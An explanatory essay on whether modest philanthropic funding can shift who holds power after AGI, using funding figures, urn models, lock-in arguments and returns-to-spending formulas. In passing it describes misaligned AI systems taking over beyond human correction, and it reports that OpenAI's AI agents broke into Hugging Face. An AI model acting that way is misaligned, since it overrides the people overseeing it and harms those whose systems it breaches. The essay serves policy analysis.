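# Whether modest funding can change the most likely political outcome after AGI, and how large a stake it would take

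## What is being asked, and how much money is in play

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions differ in strictness. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), requires the leading models to perform as well as any human on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Some writers prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Both terms come up in arguments about political power because rulers and employers have always needed large numbers of people to work, fight and pay taxes, and machines that could do the work would weaken that need.

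The question is whether modest funding, roughly what one wealthy donor or foundation could commit, can change the most likely political outcome after AGI, and how large the commitment would have to be. Some donors give money hoping to influence who holds power after AGI, but they have much less than AI companies spend. The transition happens only once, so nobody can run an experiment, and all the evidence is indirect.

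### The outcomes under discussion

A post-AGI political outcome is a lasting arrangement of power that would be very hard to undo (known as lock-in). Five such arrangements recur in the literature.

A company or small group could end up ruling because a firm that builds AGI has to decide whom the system obeys. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that by default the system will obey the chief executive or the company's ordinary governance. It adds that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. A head of state could also take control. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a leader who puts personally loyal AI systems into the military and then cancels elections.

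One dominant state, or a world government, becomes plausible if there is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves so fast that the leading project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Forethought argues that such a project could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm its rivals and stop others from catching up. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with much more hard power and can take it over.

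Several democracies could share power if they built AGI together. Forethought outlines a version with fixed, weighted votes and an interim charter that members must renegotiate after some years. It argues that giving a second government real control makes it harder for any one government to turn the project into an autocracy. Today's democracies could also survive alongside today's autocracies if progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope.

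Human influence could also decline gradually, without a coup. A government that relies on revenue from the AI sector, as some autocracies rely on oil, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Hadshar imagines American elections continuing while biased AI systems help pick the candidates, voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Carvalho similarly argues, on economic grounds, that once production and military strength no longer depend on population, elites have an incentive to dismantle public education and none to support a basic income. He presents this as unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

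In an AI takeover, no human group wins. The AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and by the time anyone notices, they are too capable for people to correct. They would take power by much the same means that a runaway human project could use, but no human would be in charge.

The five outcomes overlap. A company that became a world government would count under two of them, and gradual disempowerment could end in rule by a small group.

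### Moving the odds and changing the favourite

People often confuse whether a funder can change the odds of an outcome at all with whether a funder can change which outcome is most likely. A grant can shift the odds without coming close to changing the most likely outcome.

Outcome B becomes more likely than outcome A if the probability shifted from A to B exceeds half the gap between them, since each percentage point shifted closes the gap by two. In an invented example where A starts at 35% and B at 30%, the shift must be more than 2.5 points. If A instead starts at 60% and B at 15%, it must be more than 22.5 points.

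Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that B gains all the probability A loses. Money that makes a corporate autocracy less likely may make a state autocracy more likely and do nothing for the democracies. If B gained none of the probability A lost, A would have to fall by slightly more than the whole gap before B passed it. That is just over 5 points if A starts at 35% and B at 30%, and just over 45 points if A starts at 60% and B at 15%. In the second case, some other outcome would probably be ahead of both by then.

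The ranking also depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. Suppose A is "rule by a small group", at 35%, and B is at 30%. If the forecaster splits A into rule by a company at 20% and rule by a head of state at 15%, B takes the lead, though nothing in the world has changed. So a claim about "the most likely outcome" means little unless its author lists the alternatives. Forethought gives no probabilities for the outcomes on its own list and says that the speed and concentration of any intelligence explosion are unknown, so the actual gap between the top two outcomes is unknown too.

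A funder who wants the best expected result can ignore which outcome is most likely. If outcome B is better than outcome A, moving one percentage point of probability from A to B does as much good when they stand at 60% and 15% as when they stand at 35% and 30%. Changing which outcome is most likely is harder, and a funder could fail to do it while still spending the money very well.

### Terms for what money does

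*Leverage* is the change in the probability of an outcome per dollar spent. A convenient unit for that change is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point. If $10 million bought one basis point (again an invented figure), and the price stayed the same, a shift of 2.5 percentage points would cost $2.5 billion and a shift of 22.5 percentage points would cost $22.5 billion.

The next dollar probably wouldn't achieve as much as the average dollar so far, which is why *marginal return*, what the next dollar achieves, matters. In global health, charities pay for cheaper things first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines, so the cost of each further result rises as money comes in. *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article in the Slovene newspaper Delo, reports that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000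 to $15,000 or more as new fortunes reach charity. A donor who looked only at the average cost so far would expect far too much from the next gift.

The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that relies mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The other group would have gone in anyway, and another donor might have paid for Redwood, so the grant deserves credit only for the part of the investigation that would not have happened without it.

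A *neglected* direction has far less money and far fewer people than it could use well, such as a research question with two people working on it and a dozen qualified applicants who cannot get funding for a salary. A *saturated* direction has ample money and people, so that every competent applicant already has a grant and another million is unspent. Saturation can be temporary. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models a field that is offered $6.84 billion a year from 2028. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, but grows enough to use the full amount by 2033.

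### The forms a stake can take

A stake is the money a funder commits, whether through grants, political spending or shares. Coefficient's money for Redwood is a grant. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* gives an example of political spending: in July 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates that the shares he and his wife held were worth $500 million by mid-November 2025, and reports that the couple had moved them into a nonprofit vehicle.

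Money cannot always be moved from one use to another. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that the company says those shares will not fund lobbying or political giving in any country. One of the largest prospective pools of money therefore cannot be used for one of the three purposes.

### Money spent, money pledged and paper wealth

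Headlines about AI philanthropy mix money that donors have already paid out with pledges and paper wealth. A pledge is a promise to give, often without a date. Paper wealth is the value of shares at their latest price, which the owner can't spend until someone buys the shares.

The companies are far ahead on actual spending. LiveMint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026. That figure covers all buyers, so it is much broader than the capital budgets of the largest technology firms. Anthropic alone has signed agreements that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO at $83 per share*.

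Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. AI grants were only part of that total, and global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. Stan reports a $36 million grant to Redwood, which shows how large a single AI grant can be.

Fortune (2025) reports a larger figure from the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. She counts more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. The figure combines donors with separate budgets and covers efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it. It is also a running total, so it cannot be compared with one year's spending. The White House adviser David Sacks cited her research as evidence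 that public distrust of AI is manufactured. If he were right, the donations would have had a remarkably large effect for their size, but the total does not measure their effect on public opinion.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, shows how much the three kinds of money can differ in size. It holds 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at $130 billion in October 2025. It made grants of $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year, on top of an earlier $25 billion commitment with no time frame. The plans have little to do with who holds power. Observer (2026) lists life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and preparedness for biological threats.

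The $130 billion figure is out of date, though Olson repeated it in October 2026. It implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. PierreChuzeville values the same holding at $221.5 billion. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that valuation, 26% would be worth $325 billion, before any dilution from new shares.

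Anthropic's pledges can now be valued at a market price. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, and the stock closed at $97.17 on its first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Olson's article had valued the 5% pledge at $100 billion by assuming the company was worth $2 trillion. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). On those figures, 5% is worth about $75 billion or $55 billion.

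Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. Together they hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so the promise comes to about $120 billion. They sold about 23.6 million shares in the offering, for a little under $2 billion, and have not sold the rest of their stake.

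| Sum | What it is | Date | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.52 trillion | Worldwide AI spending, all buyers | 2026 | Spending, projected | LiveMint, from Gartner |
| $70 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | Twelve months from November 2026 | Spending, expected | Financial Express |
| Over $600 million | Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, all causes | Fiscal 2025 | Spent | Forbes India |
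| $36 million | Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Reported September 2026 | Grant | Stan |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt's tally for AI existential risk | Running total, reported November 2025 | Spent, several donors | Fortune |
| $7.6 million | OpenAI nonprofit's grants | 2024 | Spent | WTOP |
| $1 billion | OpenAI Foundation's grants over one year | March 2026 | Pledged | WTOP |
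| $130 billion | OpenAI Foundation's 26% holding | October 2025 valuation | Paper wealth | WTOP |
| $55–75 billion | 5% of Anthropic's shares | Pledged October 2026, at the November offer price | Pledged paper wealth | Olson; Khaleej Times |
| About $120 billion | 80% of the Anthropic founders' equity | November 2026 offer price | Pledged paper wealth | KQED; The Paypers |
| About $40 billion a year | New US giving from AI wealth, all causes | September 2026 | Projection | Stan |
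| $37–100 billion a year | Broad potential spending from AI fortunes | July 2026 | Estimate | PierreChuzeville, from Nan Ransohoff |
| $6.84 billion a year | AI safety, strictly defined, from 2028 | July 2026 | Scenario model | PierreChuzeville |

The projections at the bottom of the table need the most care. The $40 billion is a modelled figure from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, and is conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which only Anthropic has done. PierreChuzeville starts from a baseline of $0.22 billion for strict AI safety in 2025 and calls the result a scenario rather than a forecast. In that scenario, the money comes from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, which both become spendable in the same year. None of these figures separates out work on political power, which is likely to get only a share of the AI safety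 money.

All of this wealth depends on the same few share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that older donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed as well. One commenter on Chen's draft reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would cut the founders' $120 billion to $24 billion. Another comment suggests that this may not matter so much, since funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled.

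## Theories of whether an early push lasts

Modest funding can have only a small initial effect, so it will determine who holds power after AGI only if something later amplifies that effect or makes it last. Economists call a process path-dependent when its end state depends on early events. People disagree about how path-dependent the arrival of AGI will be.

### Why early events can count for more

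The Pólya urn, a thought experiment from probability theory, shows how a small early difference can grow. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each red draw makes another red draw more likely. The share of red balls jumps around at first, then settles as each new ball becomes a smaller fraction of the total. The share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

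In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this kind to describe competing technologies, because each new user of a technology can make it more attractive to the next. He also studied versions in which the leading technology attracts more than its proportional share of new users. One technology can then end up with nearly the whole market, even if a rival is better.

One extra red ball at the start raises red's chance of ending ahead from 50% to 75%. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the chance only to about 54%, and reaching 75% takes seven. With 5,000 of each, one extra red ball adds less than half a percentage point, and reaching 75% takes about 68.

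An urn is even harder to influence when one color is well ahead. With forty red balls and sixty blue, red has about a 2.2% chance of ending ahead, and adding one red ball raises that to about 2.8%. So a push has the most effect when the contest is both young and close.

Politics differs from the urn model in ways that mostly hurt the funder. A rival donor who sees the same opening can cancel the early push by funding the other side. A war or a new technology can also wipe out a political lead, and the model has no equivalent shock. Finally, the funder can't directly measure how much support each side already has.

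### A temporary subsidy that redirects research for good

Research can behave like the urn because scientists build on earlier work. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean sector and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. In each period, every scientist chooses a sector. A successful scientist improves one machine there by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period.

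Research is more profitable in the sector with the more advanced technology, because the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine. It is also more profitable in the sector that employs more workers, because they use more machines. Prices have the opposite effect, because the lagging sector's product is scarcer and so sells for more. If buyers can easily replace one product with the other, the first two effects outweigh the price effect, and research goes to the more advanced sector. Dirty technology starts ahead in the model, so without intervention every scientist works on it and the gap widens forever.

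A government can reverse this by subsidising clean research. During the subsidy, clean technology improves while dirty technology does not. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists keep working on it because it is more profitable, and the government can end the subsidy.

The subsidy has to be large, though, and no scientist switches sectors if it falls below a minimum. In a simple case of the model (an elasticity of substitution of 3, machines accounting for half of production, and equal chances of success in both sectors), that minimum, as a multiple of the profits from clean research, is the ratio of dirty to clean productivity minus one. If dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, the subsidy must exceed 100% of the profits from clean research, and if it is four times as productive, the subsidy must exceed 300%.

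The subsidy also has to last until clean technology catches up. If clean technology improves by 2% a period, closing a twofold gap takes about 35 periods and closing a fourfold gap takes about 70. Delay makes the subsidy more expensive, because the gap keeps growing until the subsidy begins. If the funder stopped halfway, the scientists would go back to dirty research.

The two products must also be substitutes. If they are complements, meaning that each is more useful alongside the other, scientists work on whichever sector lags until the two are level and then divide between them, so a temporary subsidy doesn't change where they end up. Even a subsidy that permanently redirects research may not prevent an environmental disaster. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that also requires closer substitution, with an elasticity of at least 2 in the example above, and an environment that starts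 in good enough condition. With weaker substitution, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists move to clean research, partly because clean technology makes the whole economy richer and machines for the dirty sector cheaper.

Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. Aghion and colleagues studied car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They found that firms innovated more in clean technologies when fuel cost more, and that a firm's direction depended both on its own past patents and on what others around it had invented. This supports path dependence in research, but the push in their data came from fuel prices and taxes, which are much larger than a donor's budget.

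Applying the model to AI requires guessing which kinds of research are substitutes. Designs for an AGI project run by one government and for one run by several might be substitutes, since the world may build only one such project. Research on keeping AI systems under control looks more like a complement to research on making them capable, because most customers want both. If so, the market would draw some researchers to work on control without a donor's help, and a temporary grant would matter less in the long run. However, the model leaves out deadlines. A grant that only brings research forward by three years could still matter a great deal if AGI arrives in two.

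### How AGI could keep an arrangement in place

Most political arrangements in history have not lasted. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that this record may be a poor guide to the future, because a long period of unpredictable change can still end in a lasting outcome. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors wanted different things, because new technologies or disasters upset their plans, or because rebels or foreign rivals beat them. MacAskill thinks AGI could speed up technological progress so much that all of these causes weaken within years or decades.

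MacAskill's first mechanism is an institution that AGI enforces. The technical case comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill summarises in four steps. First, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. Second, the power gives the AGI control of the police and the military, or ensures that all their AI systems and robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. Third, the power stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single attack can destroy it. Fourth, as the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

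The argument is strongest on how AGI could keep institutions from drifting. Human institutions change partly because the people who interpret the rules die and their successors read them differently, whereas an exact copy of an AGI would read them as the original did. Two countries could even make a binding treaty if each could verify what the other's military AI systems would obey. But the argument assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, and that someone already has the power to put it in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore argue only that such lasting institutions are possible after AGI, without forecasting that anyone will create them.

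The second mechanism is concentration of power. Competition between countries, companies and ideologies has been a major source of change, and a global dictatorship or a single dominant state would end much of that competition. MacAskill thinks a dictator may well want to stay in power for good and, without pressure to justify their views, would be less likely to reflect on them at length, though he accepts that a dictator might later give up power or rethink their values. He also sees a higher risk of extremely bad outcomes, such as torture for entertainment, because the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

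Space settlement could have a similar effect without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. A first-come rule would favour whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour whoever is richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

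The other three mechanisms deal with death and changes of mind. Immortality would let the same people hold power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Designing new beings would let the powerful choose what the next generation wants. Most of these beings would probably be AI systems. A dictator would not need to watch citizens designed never to rebel. Self-modification would let people fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to do the same with the moral views of their time.

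These last three mechanisms preserve the wishes of whoever already holds power but do little to determine who that is. A funder who wants to influence the political outcome would have to act before these mechanisms exist.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. As a simplified example, suppose the future will turn out either good or bad, with an even chance of each. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 would have moved from a 50% chance of a good future to about 79% or about 21%, depending on how the century had gone. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

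The estimate is a personal judgement. It depends on AGI arriving this century, for which MacAskill cites forecasts from the website Metaculus of 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. It also depends on his view that explosive technological progress would probably follow, that one country or alliance would then pull ahead, and that people in power would try to stay there. He supports the last point with historical examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But MacAskill's other examples include Hitler, whose regime lasted twelve years, and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for less than four. The examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, but not that they succeed.

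Even if the estimate is right, it describes only how much this century will settle. A third of the variance could disappear because two governments fought over AGI and one won, without any donor having affected the result.

### The case that effects wash out

The most common objection is that political effects fade. If an effect has a constant chance r of being overturned each year, it lasts 1/r years on average. A yearly chance of 1% gives an average of 100 years, and 0.01% gives 10,000. Most effects end sooner than the average, and at 1% half are gone within 69 years.

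Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long-run future. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) worked out how low r would have to be for a long-term project to beat a good short-term one. He imagines a philanthropist who could spend $1 million either on public health, buying about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing threats to civilisation, raising the chance that it survives the next thousand years.

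Tarsney puts that increase at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in a hundred trillion. He assumes that all of humanity's work over a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, then calculates what share of that work $1 million would buy. The yearly chance, after those thousand years, of an event that cancels the difference is r. Such an event could be a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money helped to save or, if the money was never spent, the rise of a new civilisation in its place.

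Suppose a grant saves a democracy. Its effect ends if someone later overthrows the democracy. It also ends, though this is easy to forget, at the point where the country would have become democratic again without the grant.

If civilisation eventually spreads to other stars, the long-term project is better when r is below about 0.0135% a year, which corresponds to an average duration of about 7,400 years. If civilisation stays in the solar system, r must be below about 0.0000012% a year, which corresponds to an average of about 83 million years.

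| Yearly chance that something overturns the effect | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.0135% (Tarsney's break-even, with space settlement) | 7,400 years | 87% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |
| 0.0000012% (Tarsney's break-even, without it) | 83 million years | Over 99.99% |

The break-even rates depend heavily on the other numbers, which Tarsney chose to be unfavorable to longtermism. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the second break-even rate would rise to about 0.6% a year. An effect would then need to last only about 170 years on average. So how long a funder's effect must last depends on how much the money changes the odds, which is itself in doubt.

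Uncertainty about r also strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The effect then has about a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it has about a 90% chance if the low rate is the true one and almost none if the high rate is. Using the average of the two rates, about 0.5%, would wrongly put the chance at 0.6%. The longer an effect has lasted, the more likely it is that r is low.

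For the same reason, Tarsney finds that the argument can rest entirely on small probabilities. Someone who gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and gives a further one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of at most one event per million years, should value the long-term project at more than 47 times the public health programme. Some people see this as a reason to distrust the method. One reviewer suggested that the probability of the most spectacular space scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. He concedes that the case for longtermism may depend on being willing to bet on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs.

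A project can look excellent in expected value while having almost no chance of changing anything, so a donor learns little from expected value about whether money can change a political outcome. Tarsney's estimate, a deliberate lower bound, is that $1 million changes the probability of an outcome by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, a change of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost $5 quadrillion.

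MacAskill answers the washing-out objection by arguing that r need not stay constant. A world government might entrench itself well enough to be very likely to last ten years, then use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Its chance of surviving seven stages, which last 1,270 years in total, is about 48%. If it instead faced a 10% risk every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 650,000. But a 10% risk at every stage still brings the government down eventually, so to last indefinitely it must make each stage safer than the one before.

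Nobody knows whether a real government could do that. Holden Karnofsky, who argued on his blog Cold Takes that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it up. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies part of that missing support, but it leaves open the politics of the first few decades, when a new regime would have the least protection.

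### When the direction is unknown

A lasting effect is worth funding only if it is good. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* examines the problem that we often can't tell whether an action's distant consequences will be good or bad overall. In some cases, the unknown effects plausibly cancel out in expectation. For example, holding a door open for a stranger may change whom the stranger meets and which children they have, but we have no more reason to expect those changes to do harm than good. In the harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them.

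Funding to influence who controls AGI falls into the harder case. If a donor helps a democracy build AGI first, that could stop an autocracy from dominating the world, but it could also speed up a race or give an elected leader the means to cancel elections. The donor can't assume that these effects balance out, and further research may turn up new arguments on both sides.

Even moderate doubt about whether a push will help or harm greatly reduces its expected effect. If a push would shift the odds by the same amount in either direction, its expected effect is that amount multiplied by the difference between the chance of helping and the chance of harming. A funder who is 60% sure of the direction can expect only a fifth of the full effect, and one who is 50% sure can expect none. Some philosophers think that a person with conflicting evidence shouldn't settle on a single probability. If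 the reasonable range runs from 40% to 60%, the expected effect could be positive or negative.

The record of forecasting partly supports the pessimists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Tarsney thinks Tetlock is too pessimistic about his own data, since accuracy stayed significantly above chance. But Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody can check how well people predict that far ahead.

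Lock-in is a partial answer because it shortens the forecast. If power will settle permanently within twenty years of AGI, a funder only needs to predict who will hold it then and judge whether that is better than the alternative, rather than predict the next million years in detail. But twenty years is still well beyond the range in which Tetlock's experts did well.

MacAskill answers the doubt about direction by appealing to consistency. Most people who care about the long-term future think an AI takeover would be bad. But AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so this view depends on judging that theirs would be worse than ours. Someone willing to make that judgement has no strong reason to refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

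He extends the argument to human extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If that failed, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. The standard case for preventing extinction therefore depends partly on how good other civilisations would be compared with ours.

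This argument works well against people who think we are clueless only about politics, but not against a more thorough sceptic, who can say that we are also clueless about AI takeover and extinction.

A funder could try to prevent outcomes that nearly everyone would reject. A dictatorship run by a sadist is a good candidate, and MacAskill adds that under any dictatorship, people with different moral views would lose the chance to bargain with one another. A funder could also try to keep options open, as Forethought's interim charter for a shared AGI project is meant to do. But this also favors some outcomes over others. A democracy that declines to entrench itself may later fall to people willing to entrench their own rule, and MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in good values could itself look reckless.

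### Finding the moment

A funder who accepts that some future moment will offer unusual leverage still has to recognise it. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the technologies that make lock-in possible, and that it may already be possible to start the chain of events that leads there. An early sign of reaching that point might be an ordinary-looking emergency measure, such as wider surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons.

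His most striking example is the US Founding Fathers, who helped liberal values survive for more than 250 years by writing them into the Constitution. If the United States now wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideals, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future. But they couldn't have foreseen that race, and their influence on what follows depends on who wins it. Most constitutions written since were also meant to last.

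The urn model can show roughly how much uncertainty reduces the expected gain from an early push. A funder might think there is a 10% chance that the contest has just begun, with one ball of each colour in the urn, and a 90% chance that the urn already holds fifty of each. One extra red ball then raises red's chance of ending ahead by about 6 percentage points on average. If the funder is also only 60% sure that red is the better colour, the expected gain in the better colour's chance drops to about 1.2 points. The theory doesn't provide these probabilities or the number of dollars it takes to add one ball.

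## Models of what an extra dollar buys

The cost of influencing the outcome early depends on whether anyone is spending to oppose the effort. Without opposition, the usual formula is logarithmic, which means an extra dollar achieves much more in work that few others fund. When there are opponents, economists often use a contest function, which calculates each rival's chance of winning from what each spends. A small funder looks much weaker in this second model.

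### The case for neglected work

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt modeled the case for working on neglected problems. He starts with problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a theorem or building an economical fusion reactor, and suggests that some political lobbying may be similar. In the model, each problem has a fixed difficulty, the amount of money needed to solve it, and spending less than that achieves nothing.

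Cotton-Barratt considers a funder who has little idea how much success would cost and wouldn't give more than about a 30% chance to any tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million. He treats all tenfold ranges between the lowest and highest plausible costs as equally likely to contain the true cost. If those limits are $1 million and $10 billion, there are four such ranges, each with a 25% chance. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion also adds 25 points but costs a thousand times as much.

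Under this assumption every doubling of total spending is worth the same, so the benefit follows a logarithm. If a field has already received S dollars and a funder adds x, the benefit of the addition is

k × ln((S + x)/S)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how important the work is and how readily money turns into progress. Adding $10 million to a field that has received $10 million doubles its money and gives 0.693k. Adding the same sum to a $1 billion field gives about 0.01k. The larger field must have a k about 70 times as high to match.

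| Money the field has already received | Benefit of another $10 million | k needed to match the $10 million field |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.40k | 0.29 times as high |
| $10 million | 0.693k | Equal |
| $100 million | 0.095k | 7.3 times as high |
| $1 billion | 0.010k | 70 times as high |
| $10 billion | 0.001k | 690 times as high |

For example, suppose success would raise the chance of a good political outcome by one percentage point, and the field has an even chance of succeeding before its total spending grows a hundredfold. Then k is about 0.11 percentage points, and doubling the field's money raises the chance of the good outcome by about 7.5 basis points. If the field has received $10 million, doubling that costs another $10 million, or about $1.3 million per basis point. For a $1 billion field with the same k, each basis point costs about $130 million.

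Cotton-Barratt thinks the difficulty of a problem rarely changes k by more than a factor of about ten, unless success is nearly impossible or clearly a long way off. If so, most of a 70-fold advantage in k for the larger field would have to come from importance. That is possible, since research on whether an AGI company will obey its own government may matter far more than research on voting rules for an international project that never gets built.

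The logarithm can also describe a whole field of separate problems. Suppose a field has as many problems costing between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers take the easiest problems first, the second batch costs ten times as much as the first and brings the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found that the order of work made little difference. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. As total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under the logarithm.

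Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to break down early and late in a field's development. For young fields, he cites a count of leading researchers that followed a square root curve instead of a logarithmic one. If benefits rose with the square root of spending, $10 million would do about 8 times as much good in a $10 million field as in a $1 billion field, compared with about 70 times as much under the logarithmic rule.

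Uncertainty about difficulty also makes any one funder unlikely to be decisive. The forum writer finm (2024) derives the same formula to make this point in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Suppose other funders will spend $90 million on a problem, and the best guess is that solving it takes $100 million. If the true cost could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion, an extra $10 million has only about a 2.3% chance of making the difference, even though the best guess alone would suggest that success depends on it.

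In a reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt points out that the mistake can also make extra funding look less valuable than it is. If the best guess of the cost were $500 million, the extra $10 million would look useless, but with the same range of possible costs it would still have that 2.3% chance.

### Where the logarithm misleads

The formula gives absurd answers for tiny fields. Adding $10 million to a field that has received $1,000 produces a benefit of 9.2k, about 13 times the benefit of adding it to one that has received $10 million. The benefit grows without limit as S approaches zero.

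Many projects achieve nothing below a minimum scale. If a research programme can't start without a $50 million computing cluster, raising its budget from $10 million to $20 million achieves nothing, but the formula still gives the grant a value of 0.693k. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar objection about causes where most of the benefit arrives only at the end, once all the parts are in place.

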